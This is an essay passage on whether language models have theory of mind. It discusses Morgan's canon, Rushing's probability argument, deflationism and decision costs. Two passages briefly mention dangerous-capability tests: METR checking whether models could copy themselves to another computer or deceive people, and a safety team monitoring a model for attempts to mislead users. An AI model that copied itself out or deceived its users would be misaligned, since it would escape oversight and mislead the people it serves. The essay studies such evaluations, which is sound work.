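Pang and colleagues concede that Morgan's canon "may lack justification". In *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argued that researchers should drop it and accept an explanation only when the evidence favours it, whether it involves higher or lower processes. The canon is even harder to apply to language models than to animals, because it isn't clear which processes are "lower". If a model's answer to only one story has to be explained, the rule "repeat the label" is simpler than keeping track of what Sam believes.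 But if the rule needs exceptions for stories in which Sam looks inside, hears from a friend or wrote the label herself, keeping track of her beliefs may be the simpler explanation.

In the odds formula, Morgan's canon is a reason to start with low prior odds, which good evidence can still overcome. Pang and colleagues also ask for converging evidence from many kinds of test, which is good advice whether or not one accepts the canon.

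### A rule that counts behaviour for nothing

Some critics of AI testing seem to hold a stricter view than Morgan's. On this view, which Rushing calls the overattribution heuristic, behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability in an AI system unless we have a theoretical reason to think it is. The reason might be that the system has some feature the critic considers necessary for understanding, such as a connection between its words and the things they refer to.

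A rule that behaviour provides no evidence would be awkward for people who test models for dangerous abilities, because it would discount their tests too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks to find out, for example, whether they could copy themselves to another computer or deceive someone. Deception is also closely linked to theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann recall Wimmer and Perner's point that a deceiver has to plan for the other person to have a false belief.

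Rushing proves that the rule has an absurd consequence, which the invented numbers below illustrate. Each cell gives the probability that a model has the ability.

| | It has the feature | It lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| It passes the test | 80% | 20% |
| It fails the test | 60% | 10% |

In both columns, passing makes the ability more likely, as the critics would accept once they know about the feature. But the rule also requires that passing makes no difference when we don't know about the feature. Suppose the probability of the ability is 35% whether a model passes or fails. Then 25% of the models that pass must have the feature (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%), and 50% of the models that fail must have it (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%). Models that fail the test would therefore be more likely than models that pass to have the feature that is supposed to produce understanding.

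Rushing argues that a milder rule, on which behaviour is very weak evidence, usually leads to the same problem. His proof works against a blanket rule but not against doubts about a particular test. A critic who thinks models have memorised the Sally story can say that passing that test is weak evidence of whether they have the feature. The two rows of the table would then be almost the same, and the absurd result would no longer follow.

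Rushing recommends using our best theories of cognition, rather than the rule, to judge how the behaviour probably came about. If a model behaves in a way that those theories did not lead us to expect, we should also become less confident in the theories. A psychologist who was sure that a system needs a social life to handle false beliefs should therefore have become less sure because of GPT-4, even if she doubts that GPT-4 has a theory of mind.

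### May we say that the model believes anything?

Saying that a model thinks Sally will look in the basket attributes a belief to the model as well as to Sally. Some people object to that before looking at any test results. Grzankowski and colleagues call these objectors "deflationists", and use "inflationists" for people who think that at least some talk of mental states in language models is accurate or appropriate.

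Deflationists often argue that a language model only predicts the next word. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) replies that such claims need further justification. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) adds that any complex system can be explained at several levels. We can describe a chess program as multiplying numbers or as defending its queen, and both descriptions can be true.

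Van Dijk and colleagues hold that attributing a mental state is justified when it is useful. If we see a man running towards a bus stop, we assume he wants to catch the bus, and we can then predict, without knowing anything about his brain, that he will wave to the driver. Similarly, a user can find it helpful to say that a chatbot has confused two people with the same name. But scientists may need explanations that fit with their other theories as well as useful predictions. On this view, an engineer can reasonably say that a model "thinks" Tom is in room 4 while a neuroscientist avoids the word.

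Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest form of inflationism. They argue that if we had exchanged letters with a pen-pal for years, we would assume she had a mind even if we had never seen her, and that it would be arbitrary to drop this assumption just because she turned out to be a machine. They accept that further evidence could defeat the assumption, and they limit it to mental states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires.

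A thoughtful letter is weaker evidence of a mind when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a pen-pal. The model learns from text written by people with minds, so its letters would seem thoughtful whether or not it had a mind itself. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that objections based on how models come to behave as they do are not decisive. That seems right, but such objections still weaken the evidence. Even if a model does have beliefs, it might have none about other people's beliefs, just as a three-year-old can know where the marble is and still be wrong about where Sally thinks it is.

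### The cost of a wrong answer

Two people can agree on the definition and the probability, and still disagree about whether to treat a model as having theory of mind. Treating it that way is the better choice when

probability that it has the ability > cost of a wrong yes ÷ (cost of a wrong yes + cost of a wrong no)

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model can keep track of what people believe, and an insurance company is considering letting it decide which customers have misunderstood their policies. Suppose also that wrongly trusting the model would cost the company nine times as much as needlessly paying staff to do the job. The company should trust the model only if the chance that it has this ability is above 90%, so it keeps its staff.

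A safety team is deciding whether to monitor the same model for attempts to mislead its users. Needless monitoring would do little harm, while missing a real ability to deceive would do nineteen times as much. The team should therefore monitor the model if the probability that it can deceive is above 5%. The team puts the probability higher than that, so it starts monitoring.

The company can say "we can't assume it understands people" and the safety team can say "we have to assume it does" without contradicting each other, because both are acting sensibly on a 40% probability that it does. Wrongly concluding that the model understands people would cause problems for the safety team too. As Rushing notes, critics fear that false alarms will delay useful tools or draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing.

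Morgan's canon works as if crediting a model with an ability it lacks were always a worse mistake than missing one it has. That may suit a scientist who is about to announce a discovery, but not everyone who has to make a decision about a model. How bad each mistake would be should affect what people do, but not how likely they think it is that the model has the ability.

### Consciousness and moral status

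This dispute is heated partly because of what people think it would imply if a language model had a theory of mind. Du and colleagues describe a traditional view that only conscious beings have one. Kosinski also treats consciousness, understanding and theory of mind together in his story about the replica brain.

A system might attribute mental states without feeling anything. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore advise more caution about attributing conscious experience to a model than about attributing beliefs to it.

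Theory of mind would not by itself give a model moral status, that is, make its interests matter for its own sake. A three-year-old may fail the Sally-Anne test, the best-known test of theory of mind, but her pain matters just as much as if she had passed.
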